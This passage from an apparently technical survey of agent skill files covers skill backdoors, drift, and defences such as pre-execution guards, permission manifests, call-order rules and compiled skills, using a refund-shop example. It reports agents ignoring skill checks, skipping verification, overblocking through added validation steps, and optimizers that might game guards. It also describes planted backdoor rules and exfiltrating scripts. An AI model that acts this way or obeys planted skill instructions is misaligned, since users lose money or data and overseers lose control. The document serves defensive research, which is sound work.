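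**Edit-by-edit evaluation.** Koh and colleagues propose scoring each edit separately, or removing one edit at a time to see whether the score falls. Either method could expose a rule that contributes nothing, but they tested neither. With four edits and 40 validation tasks, testing the full candidate and each version with one edit removed would take 200 runs instead of 40. Noise would still be a problem, since the backdoor rule passed the gate on its own in 3 of 10 attempts. Either method could also remove a new confirmation step that protects customers but doesn't raise the score, and wrong validation answers would make a backdoor look useful.

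**Filtering.** When Luo and colleagues replaced their models with versions trained to apply safety policies, the attack's success rate fell from 53.9% to 43.3% with the smaller model but rose from 47.8% to 51.7% with the larger one. SkillPoison's runs also contain little malicious content for a filter to detect, because they are all genuine successes.

Marking untrusted text can help when an outsider disguises that text as feedback. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* on a prompt optimizer whose practice queries were all harmful requests. Fake ratings inside the queries raised the rate of harmful responses by up to 23 percentage points during optimization. The rise was 7 points when the researchers marked the part of each query that might contain fake feedback. Tampering with the real score raised the rate by up to 48 points, and marking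 the queries would not prevent that.

**Trusted answers.** The shop could write and check its own validation answers so that an outsider couldn't directly decide which candidate wins. But the question-answering backdoor passed validation even when none of the validation answers were wrong, so the training answers need checking too. Koh and colleagues found no safe number of wrong training answers. Wrong answers to five of 50 training tasks were enough to plant the backdoor in one run, but 20 of 200 were not enough in another.

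A backdoor rule is simple to remove once someone finds it. When Koh and colleagues deleted the rule from one finished skill, the outsider's answer disappeared from all 200 marked questions, and the score on ordinary questions stayed at 174 correct out of 200. Because that score was the same with and without the rule, tests that lack the marker would not reveal it. A reviewer would have to recognize the rule in the skill's text, where it can look like an ordinary formatting instruction.

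## How skills drift after deployment

A skill can also go wrong without an attacker, and without picking up anything unsafe from earlier tasks. Suppose the refund skill passed every test on the day the shop put it into service. Six months later, the shop's agent may behave differently with it. Skill drift is a growing gap between what a skill's authors wanted the agent to do and what it does. It has four main causes:

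| What changes | What could happen in the shop |
|---|---|
| The skill's text | An edit shortens "wait for a clear yes" to "confirm the amount", and the agent states the amount without waiting for an answer |
| The tools and software | The payment service returns "settled" where it used to return "posted", and the agent never reports a refund as complete |
| The model or harness | A new model accepts "fine, whatever" as a clear yes |
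| The rest of the skill bank | Someone adds a skill for goodwill credits, and the agent opens that one when a customer wants a refund |

Only an edit to the text appears in the file's history. In the other three cases, the file is identical to the one that passed the tests.

### Changes in tools and software

The shop would soon notice the change from "posted" to "settled", because its agent would stop confirming refunds. It would be worse if the payment service kept the word "posted" but used it for payments still waiting in a queue. Every tool call would succeed, and the agent would announce refunds that could still fail. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), a study of skills for software projects, uses the term "silent staleness" for skills that a new software release has made wrong. An agent can still find and load such a skill, and no error message shows that it no longer matches the software.

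A simple monitor could check every web address, version number and setting that a skill mentions, and raise an alarm when one changes. But many of these changes make no difference to the skill. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, therefore separate a skill's passing mentions from its environment contracts, which are testable assumptions that must hold for the skill to work. Their program, SkillGuard, works in four steps:

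1. Fixed patterns find explicit mentions, such as web addresses, package versions and environment variables.
2. A language model adds assumptions that the patterns miss, such as the expected format of a response. It labels each item operational if the skill relies on it and incidental if not.
3. SkillGuard compares the operational items with a list of known changes, or with live sources such as package registries.
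4. If an item no longer holds, SkillGuard passes it to a model that repairs the skill, along with its place in the text.

Each item is a record *c* = (*t*, *r*, *v*, *e*), which holds its type, role, value and source passage. In the refund skill, one record would be (response format, operational, "posted", step 4). If the file also had a comment saying it was last tested with version 3.2 of the payment service, the comment's record would be incidental, so the release of version 3.3 would raise no alarm.

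Fan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 281 changes that broke a skill and 599 controls that did not. In 250 of the controls, a value changed in a way that did not matter. A monitor that checked every value raised false alarms 40% of the time and found only 30% of the harmful changes. SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 controls, so its true false-alarm rate on such cases is probably below 0.6%. It found between 24% and 76% of the harmful changes, depending on which of five language models it used.

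The researchers also scanned 49 real skills without giving SkillGuard a list of changes. SkillGuard flagged 12 of the 22 skills they had already confirmed were out of date. It also flagged two that had seemed current but turned out to be out of date, which brought the total to 24, or about half of the skills. The benchmark's skills are for programming, where packages change often, so a refund skill might stay current for longer.

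When the researchers told a model only that a skill was stale, it repaired 10% of cases. When they gave it the failed contract, it repaired 78% in one round. It repaired 60% with a plain description of the change and 80% with three rounds of self-revision, which used almost twice as many tokens as the contract method. Neither result is statistically different from the contract method's, so the model seems to benefit from knowing what changed, regardless of how that information is written. A repair counted as successful if the new value appeared in the text and the old one was gone, which does not prove that the skill works. All three attempts to repair a changed login method failed.

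If a payment service changed the meaning of "posted", SkillGuard would probably miss the change because the value itself would stay the same. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that SkillGuard can miss assumptions that only show up when the skill runs.

Updating a skill is difficult even with a complete record of what changed. *Repo2Skill-Evo* gave six agents the skills for an old version of a software project and all the code changes in the new version. The agents had to update the stale lines and leave the rest alone. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average F1 score, 69.7%, and MiniMax-M2.5 the lowest, 29.9%. Newer models may do better. The study used 105 releases from 57 projects, with a median of 92 stale lines per release. It chose only releases that had made part of a skill set obsolete, so it does not show how often releases make skills stale.

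MiniMax-M2.5 edited too little, changing only 22.6% of the stale lines. GPT-5.4 changed 74.6% of them but edited too much, altering on average 2.8 times as many lines as were stale. On the 20 hardest releases, telling the agents which files to look at raised their average F1 score only from 32.8% to 45.0%. The study did not test the updated skills on real tasks, so some of the extra edits may have been harmless. But broad editing is risky when a skill contains safeguards, because an agent asked to replace "posted" with "settled" might also rewrite the confirmation step.

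### Changes in the text

Small edits can add up even when each one fixes a real failure. *SKILL-KD* (2026) examined the edit histories of skills that a program kept revising, and found three patterns:

- **Edits that follow the latest case.** One rule for extracting numbers from documents first shifted toward keeping units, as in "10 mg". It then shifted toward dropping units that the question already stated, and later changed again for currencies.
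- **Bloat.** A spreadsheet skill grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including repairs for particular cells such as P6:Q6.
- **Destructive updates.** Later edits overwrote skills that had been useful.

Rewording a skill can lower performance, even if the meaning stays the same, when the model has adapted to the old wording. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in methods that alternate between training a model's weights to use the current skill bank and revising the bank to suit the current model. Developers then deliver the two as a pair, but people may later edit the bank much more often than they retrain the model.

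Let *J*(θ, *S*) be the success rate of a model with weights θ and skill bank *S*. Let *B*(*S*) be a chosen set of rewrites of the bank that change the content of its skills but keep the same skills and the same information for finding them. The pair's fragility is the loss from the worst rewrite:

Φ(θ, *S*) = *J*(θ, *S*) − min *J*(θ, *S′*), over all *S′* in *B*(*S*)

If a pair solves 80% of tasks as delivered and 68% after the worst rewrite, its fragility is 12 points.

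Feng and colleagues prove that no rewrite in *B*(*S*) can improve the delivered pair. They assume that the candidates included every rewrite in *B*(*S*) and that the final bank is the candidate that gives the final model its highest success rate. The result follows directly, because the method would have kept any rewrite that did better. Real methods only approximate these assumptions, since they try a limited number of candidates and accept those that pass a test. The proof also does not show how much a rewrite lowers the success rate, so this has to be measured in experiments.

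The researchers tested four training methods on five benchmarks, in six combinations. GPT-4o reworded the skills without changing their meaning, made them incomplete, or replaced their strategy with a wrong one. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method and benchmark | As delivered | Reworded | Incomplete | Misleading | No skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, ALFWorld | 88.8 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 74.5 |
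| SkillRL, WebShop | 52.4 | 51.5 | 47.4 | 51.7 | 45.9 |
| ReSkill, ScienceWorld | 50.3 | 39.4 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 34.2 |
| ReSkill, ALFWorld | 76.9 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 63.3 |
| Evolving-RL, Mind2Web | 25.2 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 20.4 | 15.8 |
| ARISE, AMC23 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 |

The worst rewrite lowered success by 4.9 to 12.6 points, which was 52% to 93% of the skills' benefit. Rewording alone lowered ReSkill's success on ScienceWorld by 10.9 points. In three of the six combinations, rewording lowered success more than either of the other two kinds of rewrite. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had fitted to the wording of their skills instead of the meaning. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have lost some details when it reworded the skills.

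No rewrite improved success by more than noise in any of the 18 comparisons, as the proof predicts. In five of the six combinations, at least one kind of rewrite became significantly more costly as training went on.

Feng and colleagues turned these tests into an audit called CODA. A pair passes if its skills help, rewording them changes no more outcomes than chance would, and damaged skills leave the agent no worse off than having no skills. All six pairs failed on rewording, which changed the outcome of 13% to 23% of tasks, while outcomes differed on 6% to 8% of tasks between two runs with identical skills.

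These losses do not carry over directly to a skill that SkillOpt has optimized, because SkillOpt never changes the model's weights. The model cannot adapt to the skill's wording, though the optimizer may still select wording that suits the model. The proof would also cover a fixed model if the optimizer had tried every rewrite, but SkillOpt tries far fewer, so a rewrite could easily improve the skill it produces. CODA's results do not show how much a fixed model loses when someone rewords an optimized skill.

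### A new model or harness

A model can change while its skills stay the same. Wang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Next Rollout*, measured how further training affects the usefulness of skills whose text does not change. They define a skill's marginal utility as

*M*(*s*) = success with skill *s* − success with a control text

where the control text leaves out the skill's task-specific guidance. After the model's weights changed, *M* fell for between 32% and 54.5% of the skills tested, depending on the benchmark. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, was small, and some benchmarks had few skills to test (11 in the case with the highest share).

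A fall in *M* is not always bad, because the model may have learned to do what the skill's instructions require. If a new model confirmed refunds without instruction, the skill's confirmation step would no longer raise success. The shop might then delete the step to save tokens, and would have no safeguard if the next model did not confirm refunds on its own.

Switching to a different model or harness is a larger change. Yang and colleagues transferred finished SkillOpt skills to new settings without editing them and compared their results with those of skills optimized for the new setting. The harness tests all used GPT-5.5.

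| Move | Benchmark | No skill | Moved skill | Skill optimized there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-mini | SpreadsheetBench | 36.1 | 45.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-nano | SpreadsheetBench | 23.5 | 26.5 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-mini | LiveMath | 14.7 | 19.2 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-nano | LiveMath | 23.2 | 28.8 | 27.2 |
| Codex to Claude Code | SpreadsheetBench | 22.1 | 81.8 | 80.4 |
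| Claude Code to Codex | SpreadsheetBench | 27.5 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| Codex to Claude Code | LiveMath | 40.8 | 42.4 | 56.5 |
| Claude Code to Codex | LiveMath | 35.2 | 48.0 | 78.4 |

Every skill moved to a new setting beat having no skill, and two did slightly better than the skill optimized for that setting. But the moved spreadsheet skill raised GPT-5.4-nano's score by only 3 points, while the skill optimized for that model raised it by 19. A team that compared the moved skill only with no skill would see an improvement but not learn that another 16 points were possible.

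The tests that changed the model all moved skills to smaller models, but a shop is more likely to upgrade. In *Branch2Skill* (2026), skills learned with GPT-5.4 raised the newer GPT-5.5's score from 41.8 to 73.6 on SpreadsheetBench and from 37.6 to 56.5 on LiveMath. So an upgrade can preserve much of a skill's value, although these figures come from a different optimizer and aren't compared with skills learned on GPT-5.5.

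Some skills hurt performance when they are moved to a different model. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) gave the same two spreadsheet skills to six models. One skill raised all six models' scores by 1.8 to 9.5 points, but the other lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points. *WikiSkill* (2026) found that general procedures tend to transfer well, while workarounds for one model's weaknesses can hurt another's performance. For example, a workaround might tell the shop's agent to look up every order twice because the old model often misread the first result.

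These experiments all measured task scores, but none tested whether an agent with a moved skill still asked for permission, stayed within its limits or checked its results. After an upgrade, the shop's agent could complete just as many refunds while asking fewer customers to confirm the amount. This is plausible because Han and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 carried out fewer of a skill's prescribed actions in Codex than in Claude Code. A new model might also follow an unsafe instruction in the skill that the old one ignored.

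### Changes in the rest of the bank

Adding a skill can affect the skills already in the bank. *SkillOps* (2026) uses the term "skill technical debt" for defects that may not break any single skill but make it harder for agents to find, combine or carry out skills later. For example, even a well-written goodwill-credit skill would compete with the refund skill for the same requests if its description said "Use when an unhappy customer wants money back."

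*Skill++* (2026) studied this competition in a growing bank from which a search program selects skills. In 70% of the errors, either a similar new skill replaced the right one, or generic and duplicate skills filled the available places. Rewriting each new skill's description to distinguish it from similar older ones nearly eliminated the first kind of error and halved the second. The shop could do the same by limiting the goodwill skill's description to customers who have not asked for a refund.

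Agents that choose their own skills tend to fail differently. When Han and colleagues increased the number of installed skills from one to ten, agents more often opened no skill, but they still rarely chose a wrong one. Increasing the number from ten to 30 did not cause a further steady decline. In the shop, an agent that opens no skill might issue the refund without reading the procedure.

Loading every skill avoids having to choose among them, but it can make agents much less successful. In *EconSkills* (2026), web agents solved 28.1% of 360 tasks without skills, 28.3% with five retrieved skills and 11.4% with all 50 skills in the context. *The Regression Tax* (2026) compared agents with and without skills across nearly 6,000 runs and found that a skill's description could change an agent's behavior even if the agent never invoked the skill. It also found that some skills led agents to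 skip output checks they would otherwise have made.

A bank with limited space also loses skills. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had agents learn skills for algebra, then geometry, then number theory. When the bank was full, it dropped the skills that agents used least. The agents got worse at algebra as they moved on to the other subjects.

The researchers also tested a version that merged similar skills and protected those that had been useful before. After all three subjects, it scored 0.3 to 2.6 points higher than the ordinary version. These differences are small, and they don't measure how much an agent forgot because they compare two ways of learning. For safety, the rule for dropping skills may matter more than the average loss. The shop might need its procedure for suspected fraud only twice a year, so a skill bank that drops the least-used skills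 would probably remove it early.

Forgetting was easier to see when Yu and colleagues let an optimizer rewrite an agent's whole workflow to handle complex customer-service tasks. The agent then solved 41.8% of simple tasks, compared with 52.8% when the optimizer also received a summary of the original workflow's aims and constraints. The summary also raised the success rate on complex tasks from 23.9% to 33.4%. Without it, the workflow drifted toward too many checks, as the optimizer kept adding validation steps that could reject valid actions or end a task the agent could still have completed.

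### How people maintain skills

*How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao et al., 2026) examined 84,200 skills on GitHub and 750,898 recorded changes to them between September 2025 and April 2026. After their creation, 58.5% of the skills changed fewer than five times. Typical skills probably change even less, because the study included only files with more than three recorded versions. Of the changes, 83.1% came within a week of the previous one. This suggests that developers adjust a skill while they are first using it and then leave it alone, although eight months is a short period in which to observe neglect.

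Only 35.2% of these skills contained steps for verifying results, which would help an agent notice that something had changed, and 49.6% explained how to recover from a failure. A language model classified the content and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. In a smaller group of frequently edited skills, 4.7% of the changes were to verification steps, 7.1% to recovery instructions, and 18.6% to the main procedure. Developers may add few checks because they expect the agent or a person to deal with failures.

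Edits meant to improve security often had no measurable effect. Huang and colleagues ran two security scanners on skills before and after 876 such edits. With one scanner, the number of serious warnings fell after 15.2% of the edits and rose after 12.5%. With the other, it fell after 10.8% and rose after 7.3%. It stayed the same after the rest. The scanners may miss some improvements, such as a new instruction to ask the user before deleting files, so an unchanged count does not prove that an edit failed.

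## Checks between the skill and the tool

The refund skill's limit on amounts works only while the skill file contains it and the agent follows it. A limit in the harness does not depend on the skill, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the payment system.

The chance of an unsafe action has two factors:

*P*(unsafe action) = *P*(agent proposes it) × *P*(check allows it, given that the agent proposes it)

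A skill mainly affects the first factor. A correctly programmed limit makes the second factor zero for the calls it covers. But many useful checks rely on a language model's judgment, and a model sometimes allows a call it should block.

### A second model that reviews each call

Zhang and colleagues, who found that benign skills make agents take more unsafe actions, also tested a pre-execution guard. Before each tool call, a second model receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, the proposed call and a description of the tool, and returns "allow" or "block". A block ends the run, and an error or timeout counts as a block. The guard never receives the skill's text, so a line in the skill cannot influence it directly.

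The table compares skill-using agents without and with the guard. The unguarded figures match those of Qwen3-30B, so the test seems to cover only that model.

| Benchmark | Harmless tasks solved | Unsafe action rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | 70.3% → 67.6% | 86.7% → 44.0% | 52.7% → 28.7% |
| AgentHarm | 79.0% → 71.9% | 30.7% → 6.9% | 13.9% → 2.0% |
| LPS-Bench | 60.0% → 52.3% | 66.2% → 20.0% | 55.4% → 3.1% |

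The guard cut unsafe action rates by 42.7, 23.8 and 46.2 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy on harmless tasks by 2.7, 7.1 and 7.7 points. The 2.7-point drop may be a single task, since the SafeAgentBench percentages fit a set of 37 tasks. Adding skills raised unsafe action rates by 5.3, 0.0 and 3.1 points with the guard, compared with 15.4, 7.9 and 12.4 points without it. Guarded agents with skills also solved more harmless tasks than unguarded agents without skills.

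But 66 of SafeAgentBench's 150 harmful requests still led to an unsafe action. On LPS-Bench, agents almost never completed the harmful objective, yet a fifth of runs included a violation. The guard may have blocked these runs only after some damage had occurred, because the early steps of a harmful task can look harmless on their own.

In the shop, the guard could block a refund for the customer who admits that her kettle works, because her admission is in the request. It is less suited to enforcing the confirmation step, because that rule is in the skill, which the guard does not receive. The shop would have to add the rule to the guard's instructions. The guard also cannot make the agent check the payment's status, because it reviews only the calls the agent proposes.

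### Permissions for each skill

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a permission system, which compares each call with a list. The system is unrelated to Fan and colleagues' drift checker of the same name. Each skill has a manifest, a file that lists the capabilities the skill needs, such as reading files or posting data to the web. For each capability, the manifest specifies whether to allow the call, ask the user or deny it, and it can add limits, such as restricting access to a single folder.

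Before a tool call runs, SkillGuard works out which capability the call requires and looks for it in the manifest. A shell command can do many things at once, so another model first reads the command and any scripts it runs to infer what they would do. If that analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command.

Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard with three agents on 50 skills that contained planted malicious instructions. The attack success rate fell from 35.3% to 20.7% when the instructions blended in with the rest of the skill, and from 36.7% to 18.0% when they were obvious. One document-editing skill told the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the document to an attacker's server. SkillGuard blocked the script because the manifest did not list posting data to the web.

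Many of the remaining attacks used permissions that the skill legitimately needed. An email skill must be able to send email, and SkillGuard could not distinguish sending a message the user wanted from forwarding the whole inbox to an outsider. Another attack changed politically sensitive words in a document, which requires the same permissions as ordinary editing.

The tests automatically approved every request for a declared permission, so a careful user might stop more attacks. But the researchers wrote the manifests from clean versions of the skills. A malicious author could write a manifest that listed whatever the attack required, and someone would then have to notice, for example, that a document editor had no reason to upload files.

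A manifest that lists only the shop's three tools would prevent a tampered refund skill from emailing customer data to an outsider. But it would still let the skill call `issue_refund` before the customer had agreed, because the permission does not depend on earlier events in the conversation.

### Actions that the task does not need

A skill may need a permission for one task but not for another. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, therefore judge each action against the user's current request. They call a sensitive action over-privileged if the request does not authorize it or if the agent could complete the task without it:

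over-privileged = not authorized *or* not necessary

One real skill logs focused work sessions. When a user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill's instructions also include sending the report to an outside Telegram account and collecting the computer's command history. Sending the report would be appropriate if the user had asked to share it.

SkillScope maps a skill's instructions and scripts as a graph and looks for suspicious actions. For each action, it generates requests that should trigger it. It runs the skill on each request twice, once as written and once with the action removed, and a model judges whether the second run still achieves the user's goal. Another check compares the action with what the user authorized. SkillScope found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, or 9.6%. On 200 skills that people had labeled, it found 95 of the 100 over-privileged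 ones and wrongly flagged six of the other 100.

To fix a skill, SkillScope adds a condition such as "send the report only if the user asks". This reduced over-privileged actions in the test from 472 to 54, and agents still completed all 249 legitimate tasks. When the researchers deleted the actions instead, agents completed only 144.

SkillScope writes these conditions into SKILL.md and reorganizes the scripts to match, so its protection still depends on agents following the text. Some of the remaining 54 actions occurred because agents missed a condition among other instructions. An optimizer could also delete a condition later. The shop would be better protected if it used SkillScope to find unnecessary actions and then blocked them in the harness.

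The necessity test could also wrongly flag a safeguard. Suppose the refund skill looks up a customer's past refunds to detect fraud. The customer did not ask for this, it uses personal data, and an honest customer's refund would succeed without it. The lookup is therefore over-privileged by SkillScope's definition. To avoid this, the shop would have to count its own policies as a source of authority, alongside the customer's request.

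### Rules on the order of calls

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, check a proposed call against everything the agent has done so far. Two of the shop's rules might be:

- Allow `issue_refund` for order *x* only after a successful `get_order` for the same order *x*.
- Allow a message that calls a refund complete only after `get_refund_status` has returned "posted".

The variable *x* ensures that looking up order 4417 does not permit a refund on order 4471. The second rule works only if the harness handles messages to customers as tool calls.

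VIGIL converts each call into a record of the action, its arguments, whether it succeeded and what it returned. A language model drafts the rules from a written specification, such as the skill's own documentation. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, then decides without using a model whether the proposed call would break a rule. It also identifies the call responsible.

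A rule can also require a later step, such as a status check after every refund. VIGIL cannot evaluate that rule until the run ends, and by then the agent may have told the customer that the refund is complete. The second rule above avoids this problem by blocking the announcement until the status check succeeds.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 violated a skill's specification. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, which decide on each call as the agent proposes it, and with a model that judged the whole run.

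| System | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Model judging the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

These runs suit VIGIL because many of the violations depend on the order of several calls, and because the researchers excluded runs with unclear evidence. VIGIL barely outperformed the best alternative on two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation.

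The researchers also found 34 confirmed violations in 216 runs with published skills. One skill from the data company Databricks told the agent to stop immediately if its command-line tool was missing or out of date. The version check did not return an acceptable version, but the agent continued.

VIGIL records the call to a script, but not what the script does. In one violation it missed, a script saved files to an unencrypted archive, then deleted the originals before anyone had checked the archive.

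Customer consent is also hard to check, because VIGIL's rules match text patterns and cannot interpret a reply such as "fine, whatever". The shop could add a button that the customer presses to confirm the amount. The harness would record the press as an event, and a rule could require that event before any call to `issue_refund`.

### Approval that depends on verification

Staff could judge whether a customer has agreed, but reviewing every refund would take a lot of time. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes asking for approval of irreversible calls less often as people learn more about a skill. Irreversible calls are those the system cannot undo by itself, such as sending an email or moving money.

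| Verification level | What it means | Calls that need a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nobody has established how the skill behaves | Every irreversible call |
| Declared | An authorized reviewer attests that the skill stays within its listed capabilities | Irreversible calls outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents that try to cause damage | The same |
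| Formal | A program has checked a proof that the skill stays within its list | The same |

The formal level is still a goal. A digital signature alone does not raise a skill's level. If the shop downloaded its refund skill, staff would have to approve each refund until a reviewer had examined the file. After that, refunds would go through automatically, and the harness would log them.

The test for the third level compares two lists. *D* contains the changes that actually occurred, and *S* contains the actions that the log records as approved and successfully executed. The skill passes if

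*D* = *S*

where each entry consists of an operation and its target. An action that bypassed approval would appear only in *D*, and a false log entry only in *S*.

In Metere's simulations, this comparison raised no false alarms in 5,400 normal runs and caught the planted fault in all 21,600 runs that had one. The comparison catches these kinds of faults by definition, so the result shows that the software works as designed, not that skills that pass are safe. Metere's company, Enclawed, develops the software.

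The entries leave out the content of an action. A $380.00 refund to the right card would match an approved refund of $38.00 because the operation and the target are the same, so the shop would still need a separate limit on the amount. Metere acknowledges this limitation of the comparison and notes that it also misses an agent that reads data and leaks it through a hidden channel.

### Turning a skill into a program

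These checks can stop a wrong call, but they cannot carry out a step that the agent skips. *SIGIL* addresses this by compiling the skill into a program that controls the order of the steps. A model extracts the skill's requirements, links each one to its source passage, and expresses them in a small set of standard instructions. SIGIL checks the result for omissions and inconsistencies, then converts it into code by fixed rules.

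The compiled refund skill might work like this:

1. Run `get_order`.
2. State the amount, then ask the model to classify the customer's reply as yes, no or unclear.
3. If the answer is yes, run `issue_refund` with that amount.
4. Run `get_refund_status`, and report the refund as complete only if the result is "posted".

The model cannot skip the question in step 2, because the program does not reach step 3 without an answer. But the model can still classify "fine, whatever" as a yes. SIGIL leaves such judgments to the model, along with writing text and any subtask whose steps the skill does not specify.

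The researchers tested SIGIL on 11 skills for legal and security compliance, with four models. When agents read the skills as text, they met between 26.2% and 54.0% of the requirements on average, depending on the model. With programs compiled by Claude Opus 5, all four models met 100%. With programs compiled by two other models, adherence was between 96.4% and 100%. The model that judged adherence could use the program's structure as evidence as well as the record of the run, which may have favored the compiled versions.

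Optimizing the text helped much less. GEPA revised the skills over 45 trials using adherence as the score, and GPT-4o's adherence rose only from 32.6% to 37.2%. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might benefit more from better wording, but the result suggests that adding adherence to an optimizer's score may not be enough to make an agent follow a procedure.

Claude Opus 5 built 83.7% of the mandatory requirements into the structure of its programs and left the rest as instructions for the model to follow, so perfect adherence in the test does not mean that code enforced every requirement. The 83.7% includes steps in which the program calls a model, which may answer wrongly. GPT-5.6-Sol built in 72.3% of the requirements and omitted 2.5%.

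SIGIL's own checks do not prove that the program follows the skill correctly. If the compiling model misreads a step, the program will repeat the mistake in every run. The shop would also have to stop the agent from calling `issue_refund` directly, or the agent could issue a refund without using the program.

### What the checks cost

If harmful requests are rare, a guard can do more harm than good even when it prevents serious harm. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 legitimate requests and 10 harmful ones. At the rates from LPS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues' guard would make the agent fail 77 more legitimate requests and prevent about five unsafe runs. This may be worthwhile for large payments but not for questions about delivery times. The shop could reduce the number of added failures by applying the guard only to calls that move money or disclose data.

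A block can also keep the agent from finishing its legitimate task. Zhang and colleagues' guard ends the run, so the agent cannot look for a permitted way to finish. SkillGuard lets the agent try again, and the result depends on the harness. In the tests with blended-in attacks, agents completed the legitimate task in 100 of 124 runs with SkillGuard and 108 without it. All of the loss was in Codex, where the success rate fell from 97.6% to 78.0%. Pan and colleagues suggest that some manifests lacked permissions Codex needed. Codex also tended to make a new plan after a refusal, and its average time per run rose from 190 to 365 seconds. Claude Code usually stopped after a refusal, so its runs became shorter.

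Incomplete policies cause many false alarms. Progent's 47 came from lists of permitted calls that left out some safe commands, paths or arguments. A rule can also be too broad. One specification restricted bulk calendar changes, but the model that drafted VIGIL's rule omitted the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

Metere argues that if requests for approval are frequent, busy staff will approve everything without reading it. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure how people respond to the requests. If one refund in 200 were wrong, a reviewer would see 199 correct ones for each mistake and get little practice at spotting errors. SkillGuard lets a user approve a type of call for the rest of the session, which reduces interruptions but also approves later calls that the user never sees.

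Compiling a skill can reduce token use because the model no longer has to work out the next step each time. With three of the four models, SIGIL used 21% to 45% fewer tokens than the original skills, not counting compilation. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, used more than twice as many because it completed steps it had skipped before. On SkillsBench, compiled skills also raised the average share of checks passed by 3.5 to 35.7 percentage points, so enforcing a procedure does not have to make an agent less useful.

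### Who updates the permissions?

An optimizer can make a skill's permissions out of date with a single edit. Suppose it adds a useful step to the refund skill, checking whether a parcel has arrived. The manifest does not list the delivery tool, so SkillGuard blocks the call. If validation runs with SkillGuard on, the new version will probably score badly and fail the validation gate. If validation runs with SkillGuard off, the gate may accept a skill that fails as soon as the shop uses it.

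If the optimizer could update the manifest itself, it might add any permission that raised the score. Wahi's PROCTOR separates the component that proposes an edit from the one that approves it, and the same principle applies here. The optimizer could request a new permission and give a reason, and a person or a fixed policy would decide whether to grant it.

Rules generated from the current skill reproduce any errors in it. If an edit deletes the confirmation step, neither new VIGIL rules nor a newly compiled SIGIL program based on the edited skill will require confirmation. VIGIL also accepts rules that an operator writes, so the shop could keep its essential rules outside the skill, where the optimizer cannot change them.

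Metere ties a skill's verification to the exact version that someone examined. Any edit cancels it, and the agent cannot raise the verification level itself. After each edit to the refund skill, staff would have to approve every refund until someone had verified the new version. This would be manageable with SkillOpt, which accepted only a few updates per benchmark. But a skill that changed after every conversation would almost never be verified, so staff would have to approve almost every refund.

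None of these studies tested its checks on a skill that an optimizer kept editing. Such a test should look for outdated permissions and for edits that help unsafe calls get past the check. If blocked calls lower the score, the optimizer can raise the score by making the agent safer or by having the agent describe its actions in words that the guard tends to accept. Zhang and colleagues' guard does not receive the skill, but it receives the agent's earlier steps, which the skill influences. A fixed limit on the refund amount does not have this weakness, because a $380.00 refund exceeds a $38.00 limit however the agent describes it.

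## How to measure the risk

If an optimizer rewrites the refund skill and the agent then completes more practice refunds, the shop still needs to know whether the agent also takes more unsafe actions. The shop would have to run safety tests with both the original and the new version, because the agent may have acted just as unsafely with the original.

### A test plan for one skill

The shop runs the same requests with no skill, with the original skill and with the optimized skill. Comparing the first two measures the effect of having a skill, and comparing the last two measures the effect of optimizing it. The model, harness, tools and permissions stay the same, and every run starts from a fresh copy of the order records.

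| Request | Example | Safe behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | A kettle arrived broken and the customer wants her money back | The agent looks up the order, gets a clear yes, issues the refund and confirms that it posted |
| Benign, with a fault | The payment system accepts the refund but never posts it | The agent reports that the refund has not gone through |
| Ambiguous | The customer replies "fine, whatever" to the stated amount | The agent asks again before it moves money |
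| Harmful | The customer admits that the kettle works but wants a refund anyway | The agent issues no refund |

Reasonable people may disagree about the ambiguous requests, so the shop should decide what counts as safe before it sees any results. It then scores the tool calls as well as the final answer:

- Task success = benign requests completed correctly / benign requests
- Overblocking = benign requests refused or blocked / benign requests
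- Unsafe action rate (UAR) = runs with at least one executed unsafe action / runs judged
- Attack success rate (ASR) = runs that complete the harmful objective / runs on harmful requests
- Hidden deviation rate = runs with a correct result and a failed step / runs with a correct result
- Effect of optimization = UAR(optimized) − UAR(original)

The shop should calculate the unsafe action rate separately for each kind of request, because an agent could get better at refusing dishonest requests while acting more hastily on unclear ones.

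An unsafe action rate that covers only judged runs can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues exclude a run if they found no violation but could not determine whether it was safe. On LPS-Bench, Nemotron's reported rate rose from 65.5% without skills to 66.7% with them. These rates are consistent with 55 judged runs without skills and 51 with them, out of 65 requests. Depending on the missing runs, the rate over all 65 requests could be from 55% to 71% without skills and from 52% to 74% with them. The shop should therefore report how many runs it could not judge.

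The shop repeats the tests after every edit, model change or tool change.

### A paired comparison

Running the same requests under both conditions lets the shop see which outcomes changed. Zhang and colleagues give these counts for 316 harmful requests, and the totals match Qwen3-30B's results:

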